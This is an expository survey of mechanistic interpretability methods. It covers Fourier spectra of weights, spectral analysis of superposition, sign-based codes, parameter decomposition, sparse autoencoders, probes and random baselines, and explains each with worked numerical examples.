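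The best arrangement for a linear network with a two-dimensional state is a spiral, in which each step rotates the state and shrinks it. Rotation separates inputs of different ages, and shrinking makes old ones fade once they are no longer needed. Without shrinking, old inputs would accumulate and the error would grow without limit on long sequences. The familiar limit on linear decoders also applies across time. Sharma cites an older result that a linear network's total memory, measured as the variance it can recover summed over all delays, cannot exceed the number of dimensions in its state.

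A ReLU on the output changes the best geometry, as it did in the toy autoencoder. Suppose that each step turns the state by 90 degrees and multiplies its length by 0.8, and that the task is to recall the input from three steps ago. If the network reads along the due input's direction and rescales that input's weight to 1, the weights are:

| Age of input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 (due) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
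| Weight in the output | 0 | −1.56 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.64 | 0 | 0.41 |

When the due input is zero, the ReLU removes the effect of the negative weights, so among these ages only the seventh produces false output. The remaining errors come from coincidences, as with $f_1 - f_2$. For example, if the inputs of ages 1 and 3 are both 1 and the rest are 0, the total is negative and the network outputs 0.

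Trained networks with a linear recurrence and a ReLU output use the same principle. When inputs are sparse enough, these networks store values in the half of the space where the ReLU outputs zero, and rotate each value out when it is due. Sharma found that networks switch to this geometry abruptly as inputs become sparser. Shi and colleagues note in their summary of the work that networks that also apply a ReLU to the hidden state can erase old values instead of letting them fade.

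When several features competed for the two dimensions, the networks tended either to keep a feature at every age it was needed or to drop it altogether. Keeping it for only part of that time would waste space, since a value that disappears before it is due takes up room without being used. But these are selected solutions from very small networks, and nobody knows how often larger ones would learn them.

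Sharma also suggests that superposition across time may do less harm than superposition across features. This is possibly because the network reads only the value of one age at each step, so overlap between two values stored for later does no immediate harm, whereas the toy autoencoder must read all its features at once. The advantage would disappear in a task that could require any past input at any time.

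## What can the weights alone reveal?

A trained network's weights are fixed, so an analyst can study them without choosing test inputs. But a raw weight matrix rarely shows anything recognisable. The analyst first has to rewrite it as waves, perpendicular directions, overlaps, signs or a sum of simpler matrices, and what they find depends on which form they choose.

### Fourier transforms of weight rows

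This method needs one number per residue for each neuron. If every residue has its own input coordinate, these numbers are the neuron's input weights. If the network has a learned embedding, the analyst gets them by multiplying the first-layer weights by the embedding matrix. The discrete Fourier transform of each neuron's numbers gives the power at each frequency. The share of frequency $k$ is the sum of the powers at $k$ and $p-k$, divided by the total power excluding the constant term. The same steps apply to the output weights.

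A neuron that carries one frequency has a single tall bar in both spectra. Most trained neurons in the addition networks show this pattern. Several bars mean either a mixture of frequencies or one wave that isn't a cosine. A flat spectrum means no periodic structure.

The power spectrum leaves out the phases, which contain much of the circuit. He et al. therefore extracted a magnitude and a phase from each neuron's input weights, and another pair from its output weights. The neurons' errors depend on $2\varphi$ and $4\varphi$, and they cancel if the phases $\varphi$ within a frequency are spread evenly enough. To check the spread, the researchers averaged the cosines and sines of $\varphi$, $2\varphi$, $3\varphi$ and $4\varphi$, and all the averages were close to zero.

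How large must a share be to mean anything? Suppose the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution and there are $n$ frequencies. The largest share is then, on average,

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1n\Big),$$

which is 61% for $p = 7$, 27% for $p = 23$ and 8% for $p = 113$. A peak of 60% is therefore unremarkable modulo 7 and very strong evidence of structure modulo 113.

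The group version replaces each frequency with an irrep $\rho$ and gives one matrix per irrep. For an irrep of dimension $d_\rho$, the share of power is

$$\frac{d_\rho\,\|\hat x[\rho]\|^2}{|G|\sum_g x[g]^2},$$

where $\|\hat x[\rho]\|^2$ adds up the squared magnitudes of the matrix entries. The factor $d_\rho$ makes the shares sum to 1. For a neuron on the triangle group that responds to the identity alone, every $\hat x[\rho]$ is an identity matrix, and the three irreps get shares of $\tfrac16$, $\tfrac16$ and $\tfrac23$. Random weights have the same expected shares, $d_\rho^2/|G|$. The baseline therefore differs between irreps. For permutations of five objects it is 30% for the six-dimensional irrep and under 1% for the sign.

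### When the basis comes first

The Fourier transform is invertible, so it can describe any list of $p$ numbers as a sum of waves, whether or not the network uses waves. The correct transform also depends on the group. For example, a neuron on the triangle group might have weight 1 on the rotations and $-1$ on the reflections. The transform for that group puts all the power of these weights in the sign irrep. If an analyst instead numbers the elements $e, r, r^2, s, rs, r^2s$ from 0 to 5 and treats them as residues modulo 6, the weights $(1, 1, 1, -1, -1, -1)$ have 89% of their power at frequency 1. The analyst could mistake this for a nearly pure frequency, although the network has none.

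A network's weights can have a dominant Fourier frequency even when nothing in the network is periodic. For example, in a network that adds integers from 0 to 22 without a modulus, each neuron's input weights can be a constant multiple of the straight line $x[a] = a - 11$. The discrete Fourier transform with $p = 23$ then puts 61% of each such neuron's power at frequency 1 and 16% at frequency 2.

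Shuffling the weights among the residues and repeating the transform is a common control, but it doesn't help here because it can only rule out chance, not a different kind of order. Shuffled weights would have a largest share of roughly 27%, which the line easily exceeds.

A better control looks at the overlaps between residues. For each pair $a$ and $b$, multiply the two residues' weights in each neuron and add up the products. If the neurons at one frequency have evenly spread phases, the sum is proportional to

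$$\cos\big(2\pi k(a-b)/p\big).$$

The overlap between two residues depends only on their difference modulo $p$. With $p = 23$, the residues 22 and 0 overlap as much as 0 and 1. In the network that adds ordinary numbers, 0 and 1 have an overlap proportional to $(-11)(-10) = 110$, while 22 and 0 have $11 \times (-11) = -121$. This difference shows that the network does not arrange the numbers in a circle, and the analyst can see this without assuming any frequency.

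This control is also not enough by itself. If a network gives every residue its own perpendicular direction, the overlap between any two different residues is zero, so overlaps still depend only on the difference between residues. But that network has equal power at every frequency. Evidence for a few frequency channels therefore requires both this symmetry and a sparse spectrum.

Another check is to replace the network's weights with the fitted wave. The best-fitting wave of frequency 1 gives the number 22 a weight of 1.0, when its true weight is 11, and gives 12 a weight of 2.0. A network with these weights would treat 22 as smaller than 12 and get most sums wrong. A wave can therefore account for a large share of the power in the weights and still leave out what the network needs to add correctly.

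### Singular values and overlaps

Singular value decomposition needs no basis in advance. It writes a matrix as

$$W = \sum_r \sigma_r u_r v_r^\top,$$

where the $u_r$ are perpendicular to one another, as are the $v_r$, and the strengths $\sigma_r$ fall in order. An embedding with $F$ frequencies has $2F$ nonzero singular values, in equal pairs if each cosine is as strong as its sine. Rangamani's twelve components for six frequencies match this count.

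However, singular value decomposition can mix perpendicular channels of similar strength, as it did in Rangamani's embedding. It also can't return more components than the rank of the matrix. For the pentagon of five features in a plane, it returns only two perpendicular directions, with equal singular values, and neither has to match a feature.

The overlap matrix $W^\top W$ can show all five features if the columns of $W$ are the feature directions. Rotating the neuron basis doesn't change this matrix, so it correctly shows no overlap in a rotated code, no matter how polysemantic the neurons look.

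Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, point out that the pattern is easy to read only if related features happen to be next to each other. Renumbering the features scrambles $W^\top W$. They propose using $WW^\top$ as well, which has one row per dimension instead of one per feature and doesn't depend on the numbering. The two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues, namely the squares of the singular values. For directions of length 1, they look like this:

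| Arrangement | Inner products in $W^\top W$ | Eigenvalues of $WW^\top$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated code, two features | 0 | 1, 1 |
| Two features 60 degrees apart | 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| Opposite pair | −1 | 2 |
| Triangle (0, 120 and 240 degrees) | −0.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Fan (0, 60 and 120 degrees) | 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Pentagon | 0.309 and −0.809 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Ivanov and colleagues illustrate the method with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle, and "heads" and "tails" form an opposite pair on a line perpendicular to it. $WW^\top$ has eigenvalue 1.5 (twice) on the plane of the triangle and eigenvalue 2 (once) on the line. Its eigenspaces therefore separate the two groups regardless of the order of the features.

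To describe one feature, they measure the fraction of its squared length in each eigenspace, which they call its spectral measure. Using these fractions to average the eigenvalues gives $\mathbb{E}_i[\lambda]$, and the fractional dimension from the toy models becomes

$$D_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^2}{\mathbb{E}_i[\lambda]}.$$

In the example this is $1/1.5 = 2/3$ for "rock" and $1/2$ for "heads", in agreement with the earlier formula.

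Their main theorem is that if a network's fractional dimensions add up to the full number of dimensions, $m$, every feature lies in a single eigenspace. The proof compares $D_i$ with $\ell_i = \|w_i\|^2\,\mathbb{E}_i[1/\lambda]$, whose sum over features is always the rank of $W$. The product $\mathbb{E}_i[\lambda]\,\mathbb{E}_i[1/\lambda]$ is at least 1, and equals 1 only if a single eigenvalue is involved. Hence $D_i \le \ell_i$, and the totals can match only if each feature has just one eigenvalue. In the pair 60 degrees apart, each feature has three quarters of its squared length at eigenvalue 1.5 and a quarter at 0.5, so $D_i = 0.8$ and the total is 1.6, less than the plane's 2 dimensions.

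Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy autoencoders with 1,024 features and $m$ dimensions, where $m$ ranged from 16 to 512. The features' fractional dimensions added up to nearly $m$ in every setting, although in the sparsest settings a few features spread across more than one eigenspace.

The theorem also implies that the features in each eigenspace form a tight frame, which *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) defines as a set of directions for which $WW^\top$ is a multiple of the identity on the space they span. This narrows down the shapes the features can form but doesn't always identify them. For example, if all features are unit vectors in opposite pairs, with the pairs on perpendicular lines, then $WW^\top = 2I$. The whole space is then one eigenspace, and $WW^\top$ doesn't show which features are paired.

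$WW^\top$ also loses sign information, because reversing a direction leaves $w_iw_i^\top$ unchanged. The triangle and the fan therefore have the same eigenvalues, but a ReLU decoder treats them very differently, removing the triangle's negative interference and letting the fan's positive interference through. Telling them apart requires $W^\top W$, which Ivanov and colleagues use in their full classification of shapes.

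In a toy autoencoder or an embedding, we know what each column of $W$ represents. In the middle of a language model, the columns correspond only to the previous layer's coordinates, so the eigenvalues can still be computed but describe the geometry of the matrix rather than of any features. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that they have verified the theorem's condition only in toy models.

### Codes made of signs

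In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) classify every weight as positive, negative or close to zero in networks that learn logical formulas. This keeps the signs of the weights, which $WW^\top$ discards, but drops most information about their magnitudes. They propose that a layer assigns each feature a set of neurons, called its code, and that inputs that have to be combined share the same code.

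A small hand-built layer can compute "$x_3$ and $x_6$" on neurons 4 and 10. Both inputs have a weight of 1 on those two neurons and 0 on the others. With a bias of $-1$, each of the two neurons computes the AND, as in the random construction for pairwise ANDs. Other pairs of inputs use other sets of neurons, which may overlap a little.

Adler and colleagues then looked for such codes in a trained network with 16 inputs, 16 ReLU neurons and one output. The target was true if at least one of eight pairs of inputs was fully active, and each input belonged to exactly one pair. The raw weights looked like noise. The researchers made them readable in three steps:

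1. Put the two inputs of each pair next to each other.
2. Separate the neurons with positive output weights, which provide evidence that the formula is true, from those with negative output weights, which provide evidence that it is false.
3. For each pair, list the positive neurons to which both inputs have positive weights. This list is the pair's code.

In every positive neuron, the two inputs of a pair had almost identical weights, and the bias was clearly negative, as in the hand-built layer. The code for "$x_3$ and $x_{11}$" was neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. The code for "$x_9$ and $x_{13}$" was neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14, so the two codes shared neurons 0 and 6.

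The neurons with negative output weights reduce false positives. $x_3$ and $x_4$ belong to different pairs, but both have positive weights on neurons 0 and 4, so activating them together sends some positive signal to the output. Neuron 3 also responds to this combination, and its negative output weight offsets the signal. For $x_3$ and its partner $x_{11}$, neuron 3 has weights of opposite sign, so it has little effect on the output when both are active.

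The trained network shared neurons among the eight pairs, even though its sixteen neurons were enough to give each pair its own. Adler and colleagues hypothesize that there are many more solutions with overlapping codes than without them, so gradient descent is more likely to reach one.

The weights also reveal the formula. The researchers took the absolute values of the first-layer weights and matched each input to the one whose column correlated most strongly with its own. Absolute values help because paired inputs have similar weights in the positive neurons but tend to have opposite weights in the negative neurons. This almost always recovered every pair when there was enough training data for the network to generalise. However, the procedure assumes that the formula consists of pairs, and it would return a partner for each input of any network. These matches need not be mutual, so checking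 whether they are gives some protection against false pairs.

### How codes explain capacity

Adler and colleagues next asked how many features such a layer can compute. They used 32 inputs, 16, 32 or 64 neurons, and formulas with 2 to 64 clauses. A clause is true if its four inputs are all active, and a formula is true if any of its clauses is true. The false examples were difficult because exactly three of some clause's four inputs were active. At all three sizes, training error began to accumulate when there were about as many clauses as neurons.

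To explain this, the researchers counted coding neurons, the positive neurons in which all four inputs of a clause have positive weights. With 64 neurons and four clauses, each clause had 14 coding neurons, compared with about two if the weights' signs were random. The count fell as the number of clauses grew.

A rough calculation predicts how far. Let there be $j$ neurons, $\ell$ inputs and $k$ clauses. About half of the neurons are positive, and about half of the weights in each are positive. The layer needs those negative weights, because otherwise it could not distinguish four active inputs from one clause from four that belong to different clauses. This leaves $j\ell/4$ positive weights for codes. Each coding neuron of a clause uses four of them, so the average number per clause is at most about

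$$\frac{j\ell}{16k}.$$

With 32 inputs this equals $2j/k$, which drops to 2 when there are as many clauses as neurons. The measured count at 32 neurons and 32 clauses was almost exactly 2, compared with 1 for random signs. Training error appeared once the measured count fell below roughly 1.5 to 2.

The formula isn't a strict limit, because one positive weight can serve every clause that contains its input. At 64 clauses and 32 neurons, it gives 1, the same as random signs do, so the match there is weak evidence. The match at 32 clauses is more informative. Even so, it describes a limit on this kind of code for this kind of formula, and these layers rarely computed more clauses than they had neurons.

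Positive codes also aren't the whole mechanism. In networks with 32 neurons and four clauses, they had formed by the second pass through the training data, while the error was still around 55%. It fell only later, as the negative neurons developed a different pattern. A typical one computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1 + 2x_1 - x_2 - x_3 - x_4).$$

If all four inputs are active, the neuron outputs 0. If $x_1$ and only two of the others are active, as in the hard false examples, it outputs 1 and lowers the score.

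Interpreting the signs of weights requires known inputs and a privileged basis, and an embedding has no privileged basis. For deeper networks, Adler and colleagues propose splitting each weight matrix into one part that decodes the previous layer's features and another that produces the next codes, but they call their results on this preliminary.

### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition writes a network's weights as a sum of components chosen so that only a few are needed on any one input. Finding these components requires running the network on data, so the method uses more than the weights alone. But it still decomposes the weights, and Shi and colleagues classify it separately from methods that decompose activations.

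The one-neuron code $h = f_1 - f_2$ is the smallest example. Its weight matrix is $W = (1, -1)$, which has rank 1, so singular value decomposition returns $W$ itself. Parameter decomposition can instead split it into

$$(1, -1) = (1, 0) + (0, -1).$$

When only $f_1$ is active, the second component multiplies zero, so deleting it changes nothing. Each component now handles one feature, and there are more components than dimensions.

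Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), using three training objectives. The components must add up to the original weights, the few that matter most on an input must reproduce the network's output, and each component should have low rank. They used gradients to estimate how much each component matters.

They tested the method on toy autoencoders, where the correct decomposition is known. Each component should contain one column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere. The average cosine similarity between the components and the true columns was 0.998 for five features in two dimensions and 0.996 for 40 features in ten dimensions. But the components were too short, at 89% and 94% of the true length respectively, and training on the five-feature network was brittle. The method also found the expected components in two networks trained to compute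 more ReLU functions than they have neurons, though less cleanly when the computation spanned two layers.

Each of these components is as large as the whole network, so the method needs a lot of compute and memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) instead uses rank-one pieces of single weight matrices, called subcomponents. It also replaces the gradient estimates with a direct test. A small auxiliary network predicts each subcomponent's importance on the current input as a number $g$ between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between $g$ and 1 and requires the output to stay the same, while a penalty pushes every $g$ towards 0.

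The random numbers matter because deleting all the supposedly unimportant components at once can give the wrong answer. In the one-neuron example, let $f_1 = f_2 = 1$, so that $h = 0$. Deleting both components leaves $h$ at 0, so both look unnecessary, but deleting only one changes $h$ to 1 or $-1$. Random partial deletions reveal this cancellation. The new method recovered the known components in all the earlier toy models and in two harder ones that its predecessor struggled with.

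### From toy models to a small language model

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied the stochastic method to a two-layer transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of a marker and copies the symbol after it. Five of the six attention matrices examined needed one subcomponent each, and the sixth, which carries the identity of the copied symbol, needed eleven. The stochastic method matched the network's output with fewer pieces than a method based on singular value decomposition needed. The outputs were similar, but the decomposed network's first-layer attention differed noticeably from the original's.

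They also decomposed GPT-2 small, an early language model, using only two sentences, one about basketball and one about golf. Together, the sentences needed 96 subcomponents. Removing the subcomponents specific to one athlete's name made the model much less likely to predict the right sport. This tests the subcomponents well for those sentences but leaves nearly all of the model unexplained.

The largest model decomposed on general text has 67 million parameters and four layers. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained it for *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* and decomposed its 24 weight matrices, leaving out the embedding. They made the deletion test stricter by also searching for the combination of permitted deletions that damages the output most.

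They also had to stop unrelated pieces from merging. Suppose that in the one-neuron code each feature is active on 10% of inputs, with a random value. The merged component $(1, -1)$ is needed on 19% of inputs, while the two separate components are needed on 10% each, or 20% in total. A penalty on the number of pieces in use is therefore slightly lower for the merged version. The new penalty for a piece needed on $n$ inputs of a batch is proportional to $n\log_2(1+n)$. For 1,000 inputs, this expression is about 1,440 for the merged component and 1,332 in total for the separate ones, so the separate version now has the lower penalty. In the language model, some subcomponents still seemed to do two unrelated jobs depending on the sign of their input.

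Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, about 10,000 remained in use after training, and an average of 205 were important at each position in the text. How well the reconstruction worked depended on how the researchers deleted the rest. The original model's loss was 2.71. The reconstruction's loss was 2.72 with every subcomponent kept and 2.84 with random deletions, a level the original had reached after 27% of its training. Worst-case deletions did far more damage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' output distributions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for such deletions and 25 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness would not necessarily be desirable, but these results show that many supposedly unimportant subcomponents still affect the output in some combinations.

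The total number of subcomponents in the decomposition doesn't establish that the model represents more features than it has dimensions. Ten thousand subcomponents across 24 matrices is an average of about 415 per matrix, and each matrix has room for up to 768 perpendicular directions. Individual matrices could have more than 768 subcomponents, but counting subcomponents doesn't measure how many features are recoverable.

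Parameter decomposition also relies on different inputs using different parts of the network, whereas frequency channels are active on every input. In a network that adds modulo $p$, the method might still separate neurons that are inactive on different inputs, but sparsity alone would not lead it to group the weights by frequency.

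## What can activations reveal?

Activations depend on the input, so an analyst can compare a layer's activation vector $h$ with known properties of each input. The results depend on which inputs the analyst chose and on the kinds of structure the method can find.

### Four ways to read a layer

Analysts use a supervised probe to look for a property they have already named. A linear probe predicts the property's value $f$ as $\hat f = v^\top h + c$, with $v$ and $c$ chosen to minimise the squared error on labelled inputs. The probe has to be scored on new inputs, because a probe with many weights can fit labels that are unrelated to the activations. With random activations from 512 neurons on 529 inputs (the sizes in the addition network of He and colleagues), a linear probe reaches an average $R^2$ of 0.97 on the inputs used to fit it. A simpler supervised method takes the property's direction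 to be the average activation over inputs that have the property, minus the layer's average activation.

For a periodic property, the analyst can regress each neuron's activation on a cosine and a sine:

$$h_j(a) \approx c_j + \alpha_j\cos(2\pi ka/p) + \beta_j\sin(2\pi ka/p).$$

If the inputs contain every residue equally often, waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated, so their $R^2$ values can be added. If some residues are more common than others, the analyst has to fit all the candidate frequencies together. As with the spectra of weights, the fit is informative only if it is good and uses just a few frequencies.

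Principal component analysis needs no labels. It finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Like singular value decomposition of the weights, it can't return more directions than the layer has dimensions, and it can't separate directions of equal variance.

A sparse autoencoder also needs no labels, and it can return more directions than dimensions. It computes

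$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Uh + b), \qquad \hat h = Dz + c,$$

where the entries of $z$, called latents, usually far outnumber the neurons. Each column of $D$ is a candidate feature direction. Training minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1\big].$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the sum of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The columns of $D$ usually have length 1, since otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty with small latents and long columns. Some variants replace the penalty with a rule such as TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest latents for each input.

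### Twelve points on a circle

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents the numbers $a = 0, \dots, 11$ at the points

$$x_a = \big(\cos(2\pi a/12),\ \sin(2\pi a/12)\big),$$

like the hours on a clock face, with each number equally common. What does each method report?

A linear probe for "is the number 0?" has an $R^2$ of only $2/11 \approx 0.18$. But the point for 0 lies further to the right than any other, so a threshold on the probe's output classifies all twelve numbers correctly. For "is the number odd?", the linear probe has an $R^2$ of zero, and the best threshold on any linear probe's output gets only seven of the twelve right. Yet the activation determines whether the number is odd, so a more flexible decoder would classify all twelve correctly.

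Regression on cosines and sines gives an $R^2$ of 1 at frequency 1 and 0 at every other frequency. The frequency depends on how the analyst numbers the points. If the points were the twelve notes of the musical scale arranged in fifths, and the analyst numbered them by pitch, the same circle would have frequency 5.

Principal component analysis finds two components, each with half the variance. This correctly identifies a plane, but two unrelated features of equal strength would give the same variances. Only a plot of the points shows the circle.

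A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct the twelve points exactly in several ways:

| Latents | Directions | Average sum of latents | Average number active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The two axes, with an offset $c = (-1,-1)$ | 2 | 1.83 |
| 4 | Both directions along each axis | 1.24 | 1.67 |
| 6 | Every second point | 1.08 | 1.5 |
| 12 | Every point | 1 | 1 |

The reconstruction error is zero in every row, so for small $\lambda$ the penalty decides, and it favours twelve latents. Each of these latents detects one point:

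$$z_a = \mathrm{ReLU}(7.46\,x_a^\top h - 6.46).$$

This equals 1 at its own point and 0 at the others. The average sum can't fall below 1 for an exact reconstruction, so adding a thirteenth latent would not lower it.

Each of the twelve latents has a clear meaning, so an analyst who inspected them might conclude that the layer packs twelve features into two dimensions. The regression suggests two features, a cosine and a sine, in two dimensions. Both descriptions give exactly the same activations on these inputs, so we can't choose between them from the activations alone. Labels don't help either, because the mean-difference method, given a label for each number, returns the same twelve directions as the autoencoder.

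The penalty can also hide frequencies by merging them. Suppose an embedding represents each residue as a point on five circles, one per frequency. If separate latents detect the position on each circle, their values sum to 5. A single latent for the residue, with a direction that spans all five circles, needs a value of only $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$. With enough latents, the autoencoder would therefore learn one latent per residue instead of separating the frequencies.

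In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) found that autoencoders trained on a continuous circle do split it. The loss kept falling slightly as dozens of latents divided the circle into ever smaller arcs. When the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the autoencoders no longer divided the shape this way and the loss levelled off early. This may be because a detector like the one above has a fixed threshold, so it misses the point it should detect at distance 0.5 and also responds to neighbouring points at distance 2.

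Michaud and colleagues worry that splitting a common circular feature across many latents could leave too few for rarer features. In one simulation with a single such feature, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Whether this happens in practice depends on the shapes and frequencies of real features, which are unknown.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three outcomes for curved features. A small group of latents can span the whole shape, separate latents can each cover a piece of it, or many redundant latents can overlap on it. In synthetic data with known shapes, the first outcome was most common when about four latents were active at once. To reassemble shapes that an autoencoder had split, they modelled which latents tend to fire together and which exclude one another, and this recovered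 the correct groups in the synthetic data. The twelve detectors would show such a pattern, since no two of them ever fire together.

### Reading joint patterns of neurons

The four methods above look for directions, but information can also lie in a combination of neurons that are individually uninformative. For example, suppose two neurons have activations $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the network's output is $x_1x_2$. The two activations together determine the output, although neither correlates with it.

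Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, search for such combinations. They reduce each neuron to two states, $x_i = \pm1$, and write the output as

$$f(x) = \sum_S \hat f(S)\prod_{i\in S}x_i,$$

where $S$ runs over all subsets of the layer's neurons. The coefficient $\hat f(S)$ is the average of the output times the product, taken over all $2^n$ patterns of $n$ neurons. In the example, the pair has coefficient 1 and each neuron alone has coefficient 0. This is another group Fourier transform. Sign patterns form a group under multiplication, and the products are its irreps.

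Checking every subset of neurons is impossible for a large layer, so Reing and colleagues adapt the Goldreich–Levin search algorithm. It builds subsets one neuron at a time, uses samples to estimate the total squared weight of each subset's possible extensions, and drops the subsets for which this total is too small.

Real inputs produce only a few of the possible patterns, and the method sets the output to zero on the rest, so different subsets of neurons can have the same coefficient. In an example with five neurons and four observed patterns, the output always equals each of $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_1x_2$, while $x_5$ is constant. Eight subsets, including the full set of five neurons, then have the same coefficient. The method therefore rejects a neuron that adds nothing to those already in the subset.

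On a known function of four binary variables, activation spectroscopy recovered each variable's importance exactly, while eight other methods had errors between 0.03 and 0.19. The comparison somewhat favours activation spectroscopy, because importance was measured as a sum of squared Fourier coefficients. In a language model trained to classify emotions, the method found sets of up to four neurons. Intervening on these sets changed the predicted class for 32.4% of 6,400 sentences. But the effect of a whole set differed from the effect of its individual neurons in only 0.96% of cases, so the evidence for joint codes in that model is weak.

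Reducing neurons to two states also discards information. If the circle of twelve points is rotated by 15 degrees so that no point lies on an axis, the signs of the two neurons identify only a point's quadrant, and each quadrant contains three points.

### Six levels of claim

"The layer represents this feature" can mean several things. Shi and colleagues separate six claims, which need different kinds of evidence:

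| Level | Claim | Where the methods fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The feature is statistically encoded: some decoder predicts it better than a guess that ignores the activations. | A probe or regression that succeeds on new inputs. A large coefficient in activation spectroscopy is similar evidence about the output. |
| 2. Accessibility | A decoder from a stated class recovers the value to a stated tolerance. | A probe or regression with a high enough $R^2$. |
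| 3. Identification | The method has found the network's own feature directions, up to order, sign and scale. | The aim of sparse autoencoders, which they reach only under further assumptions. |
| 4. Functional substitution | The network still behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces its activations. | A sparse autoencoder, or the leading principal components, inserted into the network. |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. | An intervention on a direction or set of neurons that any of the methods found. |
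| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts new counterfactuals that it was not fitted to. | None of these methods alone. It takes an account of the whole computation. |

Principal components can't support a claim at any of the first three levels until the analyst compares them with a named feature. A claim at one level doesn't necessarily imply the claims at earlier levels. For example, the twelve-latent autoencoder satisfies level 4 because it reproduces every activation on the circle exactly, but this doesn't establish whether it satisfies level 3.

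Evidence at level 6 is rare. Shi and colleagues describe one attempt, from the May 2026 report *Circuits Updates*. A language model had to predict which of several similar-looking latents would steer another model's answer to a prompt. Given only the inputs that activated each latent most strongly, it scored 0.457 on a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Adding each latent's connections to later latents improved the score to 0.381, which is still closer to chance than to a perfect ranking.

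### Why good reconstruction does not identify directions

A sparse autoencoder can return the wrong directions even when the true ones are perpendicular and its reconstruction is perfect. Suppose the features "mentions an animal" and "mentions a dog" have perpendicular unit directions $w_1$ and $w_2$. The second feature is active only when the first is, so the activation is 0, $w_1$ or $w_1 + w_2$. An autoencoder that uses the true directions needs two active latents for a dog, whose values sum to 2. Another autoencoder can keep $w_1$ for other animals and represent dogs with a single latent in the direction $(w_1+w_2)/\sqrt2$, which needs a value of only $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$.

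The animal latent now doesn't activate on dogs, although its description still looks right on every input that does activate it. Researchers call this absorption. Shi and colleagues give a version with columns of unequal length, but the calculation here shows that fixing the lengths doesn't prevent absorption. Superposition doesn't cause it either, since the features don't overlap.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how often autoencoders find known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, made about 20 features active at a time, and trained autoencoders with the same number of latents as directions. When all the features were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. One of the three reached a cosine similarity of 0.8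 for only 3 of the 3,200 directions.

The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of the directions, so the data contained enough information to identify them, and the other designs failed to extract it. When some features were much rarer than others, explained variance was about 71% for all four designs, but TopK found 43% of the directions and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all belonging to the most common features.

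An analyst with unlimited data can be sure of recovering the feature directions if the features are independent, each takes a continuous range of values and is sometimes active alone, and no two have parallel directions. Whenever feature $i$ is the only active one, $h$ lies on the line through $w_i$. If several features are active, $h$ has zero probability of landing on any particular line. The lines that contain a positive share of the activations are therefore exactly those along the feature directions.

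This argument fails if the features take only the values 0 and 1, because each combination of features then produces a single point, which also lies on a line of its own. Similarly, it fails for the circle because there are only twelve possible activations, and the lines through them look like the directions of separate features.

The available theorems also depend on strong assumptions. Bhalla and colleagues prove one for a curved feature that lies in a $k$-dimensional subspace. It requires that:

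- exactly $k$ of the autoencoder's directions span that subspace;
- no two directions in the whole dictionary have a cosine similarity, ignoring sign, of $1/(2k-1)$ or more;
- the reconstruction error is small.

An idealised sparse decoder then represents the feature using only those $k$ directions, with a small error. For a circle, $k = 2$ and the similarity must be below $1/3$. Neighbouring directions in the twelve-latent solution exceed this limit, with a similarity of 0.87. The theorem assumes the dictionary already contains the right group, so it doesn't guarantee that training will find one. It also doesn't cover the trained encoder.

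Shi and colleagues also collect results on finding unknown directions. One guarantees that a variant of the sparse autoencoder recovers them if a particular statistical model generates the activations. Another shows that the best solutions to the usual objective match the true features only when those features are extremely sparse. To apply such a theorem to a trained network, an analyst has to check its assumptions about features that nobody has yet identified.

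### How well do random baselines score?

If the true features are unknown, an analyst can compare a method's score with the score it gets when part of the system is random. For probes, the natural comparison is an untrained network, because Hänni and colleagues proved that suitable random layers already make every pairwise AND of sparse inputs readable. The reading error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the layer's width.

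Probes also succeed on untrained networks in practice. Shi and colleagues report a study of networks trained on chess games, in which probes on a randomly initialised network scored 0.89 for whether a player may castle. Much of the answer can be inferred from the move number and the notation of the game. On a stricter test, which measured how well the latents of sparse autoencoders reconstruct the board, the trained network scored 0.85 and the random one 0.01. The autoencoders had therefore found real information about the board, but not all of it, since linear probes on the trained network reached 0.98.

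Human interpretation needs a baseline too. In another experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, people looked at the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT and found a common pattern in 80% of the sets. They also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences.

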